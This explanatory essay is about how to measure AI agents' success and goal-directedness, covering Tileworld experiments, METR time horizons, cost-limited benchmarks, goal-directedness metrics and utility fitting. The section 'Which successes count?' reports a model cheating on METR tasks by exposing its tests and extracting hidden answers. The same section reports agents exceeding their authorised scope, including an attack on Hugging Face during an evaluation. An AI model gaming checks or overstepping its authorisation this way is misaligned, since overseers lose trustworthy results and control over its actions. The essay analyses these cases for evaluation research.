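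Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one tick of the clock, and planning takes two. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 12 ticks, while a cautious agent, which plans before every step, arrives after 30. If the hole lasts 20 ticks, only the bold agent scores. But if the hole vanishes after five ticks, the bold agent walks another seven steps towards a hole that is gone, while the cautious agent soon notices and picks another target. If planning took no time, replanning before every step would not delay the cautious agent.

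Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, while cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning was quick.

Pollack later repeated the test in a richer Tileworld. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, the agent also has to maintain its fuel supply, can stockpile tiles, and earns more for tiles that match the shape of the hole. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination, or 7,854 runs in all.

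The most committed agent had the higher average score at every speed, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest speeds. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. Pollack explains that in a slow world there are few new options to filter out and plenty of time to consider them. As change speeds up, the agent loses more by spending time thinking, so commitment helps more. But in a very fast world the agent completes few tasks anyway, so each opportunity that the filter hides is a larger loss.

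Her results differ from Kinny and Georgeff's on whether caution is ever the better strategy, which is not surprising because the experiments used different worlds and somewhat different kinds of filtering. Neither experiment supports a general rule about how often an agent should reconsider. In both, the researchers could compare the agents only because they had fixed the points beforehand. Filling a hole is a goal that an agent either meets or misses, but its score depends on how many holes it fills and how much each is worth.

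### Which successes count?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a system's results as a "time horizon". It gives the system software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the system's successes and failures to find the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours completes about half the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

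In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model made by OpenAI, than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. In one task, the model revealed the tests it would face by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

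The estimated time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

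The same problem can arise with a delivery robot if an office counts a parcel as delivered when an entry appears in its log. Suppose that, out of 100 parcels, the robot delivers 60, fails to deliver 20, and falsely logs the other 20 as delivered. It scores 60 per cent if the office counts the false entries as failures, 75 per cent if it leaves them out (60 out of 80), and 80 per cent if it accepts them.

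If the goal is for parcels to arrive, the robot's correct score is 60 per cent. It scores 80 per cent only if the goal is to produce log entries, which nobody wanted for their own sake. So even a goal that an agent either meets or misses needs a precise statement of what counts as meeting it. For many software tasks, that includes how the agent meets the goal. A program that passes every test because it contains a stolen list of answers is no use to someone who wanted one that works on new inputs.

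But 60 per cent may understate how many parcels the robot could have delivered. Perhaps it could have brought ten of the missing 20 upstairs and took the easier way because the log allowed it. METR was mainly trying to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, and a task on which the model cheated is weak evidence of inability. Leaving such tasks out doesn't solve the problem, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data at all. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

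OpenAI has since tested a newer model for a related fault, exceeding its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It built the test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only one kind of violation, so a model that stayed within its target could still look for the answers to a coding task.

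Even when agents don't cheat, the tasks they complete in tests are an imperfect guide to how they will do at work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee also points out that the tasks in most tests are self-contained and easy to check. At work, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree at the end about whether somebody did the job well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

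### Putting a price on success

An agent's score also depends on the resources it is allowed to use. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that few of its tasks require efficient use of a limited resource.

One remedy is to make the limit part of the test. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI ran its FrontierMath Erdős test with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. The result of such a run measures something different from the result across all attempts, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt solved it.

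Repeated attempts can greatly increase the share of problems a system solves. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems in a single $300 attempt. With one attempt at each, it solves about ten problems and costs at most $30,000. With 20 independent attempts at each, its chance of solving a given problem at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, so it solves about 88 problems for up to $600,000. The same system can therefore be accurately described as solving 10 per cent or 88 per cent of the problems, depending on the number of attempts.

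Which figure is more useful depends on the user. A mathematician who badly wants one particular proof may not care how many attempts it takes, provided she can recognise a correct one. Somebody with many problems and a fixed budget needs the first figure. A limit also has the usual drawback of a yes-or-no goal, since a solution for $301 counts as a failure.

METR has proposed a measure without such a cut-off, which it calls the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compares how much improvement a person and an AI system each achieve for the same money, including wages, computing power for experiments and the cost of running the AI. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two do equally well. The AI achieves more than the person at smaller budgets and less at larger ones. Suppose people improve a program by 1 per cent for every $2,500,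 and an AI system achieves 1 per cent for its first $1,000 and then nothing more. The expenditure horizon is $2,500, because people must spend that much to match the AI's 1 per cent.

METR tested AI models on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six AI models try to improve an already very fast version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively.

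The Decoder notes that METR considers its figure for human costs very uncertain. The measure also requires a common unit for results and resources, which Simon thought agents generally lack. METR could use one because every improvement in the competition was a faster training time and every resource had a market price, but few goals meet these conditions.

### Having an ability and using it

An agent that misses its goal may lack the necessary ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

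$$GD = \frac{E[R_{\text{agent}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full use}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here *R* is the result on the task. "Random" is an agent that picks actions at random, and "full use" is the best possible agent with the same relevant abilities as the tested agent. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. A random choice of blocks gives 15 centimetres on average. Two agents each build a tower of 16 centimetres. The first can measure blocks accurately enough to reach 17, so it achieved only half of its possible gain over a random choice and scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. The second measures too badly to do better than 16, so it scores 1.

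Bounded optimality similarly allows for an agent's limits. The definition used by Richens, who also worked on this study, compares an agent with the best that any agent could do, so it makes no such allowance.

In the experiments, language models stacked simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging four readings halves it. There were four main tasks:

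- build the tallest tower of two blocks after measuring them
- given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible
- build those two towers, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts the work
- do all of this without knowing the heights at the start

To measure each model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of these tasks separately. In one test, a model only had to estimate the height of a single block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of what an agent with the errors measured in these tests would achieve if it used its abilities fully. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each model 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

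Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results on tasks that required measuring did not rule out that they were fully goal-directed. The most common fault was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower.

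The models' goal-directedness did not always match their ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but no better than the others when they also had to plan the arrangement. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built imperfect towers in the same task, yet used nearly all their ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its result, but the result still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

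The measure depends on a model trying harder at a small task than at a large one. If the model is just as careless when measuring a single block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The model must also understand how the parts fit together. For three of the four tasks, the researchers had to remind the models that their first idea might not be the best.

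Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the missing measurements may have another explanation, because developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that balances brevity against the tower's height may stop measuring at the right point for both goals together, just as a robot should stop planning when the delay would do more harm than further planning would do good. It would then score poorly on the goal in its instructions despite balancing the two goals well. The tests measure only the goal in the prompt, so they can't distinguish this from carelessness, though the difference hardly matters to someone who wanted a tall tower.

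All eight models are now old, and the experiments used only one simulated environment. A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), again begins with ordinary capability tests, then changes the environment and adds further goals. Its agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult and with goals that were steps towards another goal. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

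### Does goal-directedness depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is more goal-directed the better we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it maximises a given utility function. For example, if the assumed goal is to reach some cheese, a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese is more goal-directed than one that wanders about.

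If there is no cheese in the maze, however, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse can't be told apart from an optimal one. The same is true if every path ends at the same place. MacDermott and colleagues can handle some of these cases by giving a score of zero to any goal that the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this solution depends on how the observer models the situation, but they allow that Everitt and colleagues' separate test of ability might handle such cases.

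Their objection about how to describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Each description fits what it did. An observer can rule some of them out by replacing the cheese with bread or taking the other mouse away, but can always add a detail to the description that no test has covered. A second mouse adds a further problem, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be trying to mislead its rival. To find out which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the amount of computation this takes grows very quickly.

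Some researchers look inside the agent instead. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call a policy goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many "sparse" reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise such systems from their internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same goal can take very different forms inside different systems. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

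To support this, they trained up to 1,000 very simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's weights (its internal numerical settings) which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the tasks involved sorting points into two groups, not pursuing anything over time. A classifier that reads a system's activity as it runs also has different information from one that reads only its weights.

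The argument applies fully to an observer who has to discover an unknown goal, but it matters much less to an office that has already chosen the goal. The office can see whether the parcel arrived without settling whether the robot's goal was to deliver it or only to reach room 412. It needs to know which goal the robot has when it changes the task, for instance by moving the recipient to another room. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying such cases by running agents in realistic simulations and observing how persistently they act and how they respond to changes. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

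### Utility functions fitted to stated choices

Everitt and colleagues gave each model a goal and observed what it did. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues instead gave language models no goal, asked them to choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted a utility function to the answers.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the method treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that the model chooses *A* over *B* is then

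$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are equal, each outcome wins half the time. If *A*'s average is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks *A* about 84 per cent of the time.

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices between pairs of outcomes avoids the triviality objection, that some utility function fits any behaviour. 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, but the function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers. It could not fit the choices well if the model often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that the function fitted larger models' choices better, and concluded that preferences become more coherent as models get larger.

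A good fit is evidence only that the agent is coherent, and the reversed delivery robot would be coherent too. But people can also inspect the fitted function to see which outcomes it ranks highest. If "parcel in the lift shaft" were at the top, an office would know that the robot was unsuitable.

Later work has questioned whether the answers are stable enough for this. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that the preferences of leading language models varied a great deal with the format of the question. Similarly, the students reversed their choice of job when they had to fill in a salary. If a different format produces a different utility function, it is unclear which of the two the model has, or whether it has either outside the questionnaire.

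Because the questions force a choice, they also hide any gaps in a model's preferences, and the answers may reflect something other than preferences. For example, a model might always pick whichever option comes first. If the researchers ask each question in both orders and average the answers, each outcome wins half the time, and the fitted function records indifference, even though the model chose by position and not by outcome.

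A model's stated choices also may not match what it does on a task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, but it didn't. A utility function fitted to its statements would have predicted more measuring. Observing a model on a task is therefore a better way to predict how it will act than asking what it would choose.

### Agents with goals and budgets

Most of these tests treat the agent's resources as part of the experimental set-up. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) proposes that computer scientists define software agents partly by their goals and resources. The basic unit of an operating system is the process, a running program to which the system allocates memory and processor time. Foster summarises the difference as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

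He describes an agent by four components:

- a goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change
- a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the agent is running
- a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next
- an interface, which determines what the agent can observe and do

This definition is much narrower than Russell and Norvig's. The two-square vacuum cleaner doesn't qualify because its designer fixed its rules in advance, and neither does a language model without lasting memory. A delivery robot qualifies if it works out its own route from an instruction and remembers which corridors are usually crowded.

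Foster bases his account on Simon's bounded rationality, and suggests judging whether an agent's decisions were reasonable given the information, time and resources it had. Those resources include money, risk and the attention of the people supervising it, and the agent has to decide how much of each to use in making a decision.

Operating systems usually stop a process that exceeds a fixed limit. Foster wants agents to take a budget into account when they plan. Suppose an office gives a software agent $50 to find a replacement part by noon. With a fixed limit, the agent might spend $49 on searches and stop without finding a part. With a budget, it would estimate the cost of each search beforehand and, as the money ran low, switch to a cheaper method, accept a less suitable part or ask for more money. The system should also be able to step in before the agent overspends, because stopping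 it afterwards doesn't recover the money.

He distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do. An agent able to delete a database may not have permission to delete it to achieve its goal. This distinction would rule out some of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcuts even if the task description mentioned only the tests.

Foster doesn't claim to have a formal theory. He deliberately leaves open what it means for a goal to be satisfied. His unanswered questions include who may change a goal, which restrictions a subgoal inherits and when an agent should give up. He also expects goals to conflict, so that agents have to make trade-offs. An office that adopted his definition would still have to tell its agent how much a missed deadline matters compared with an overspent budget.
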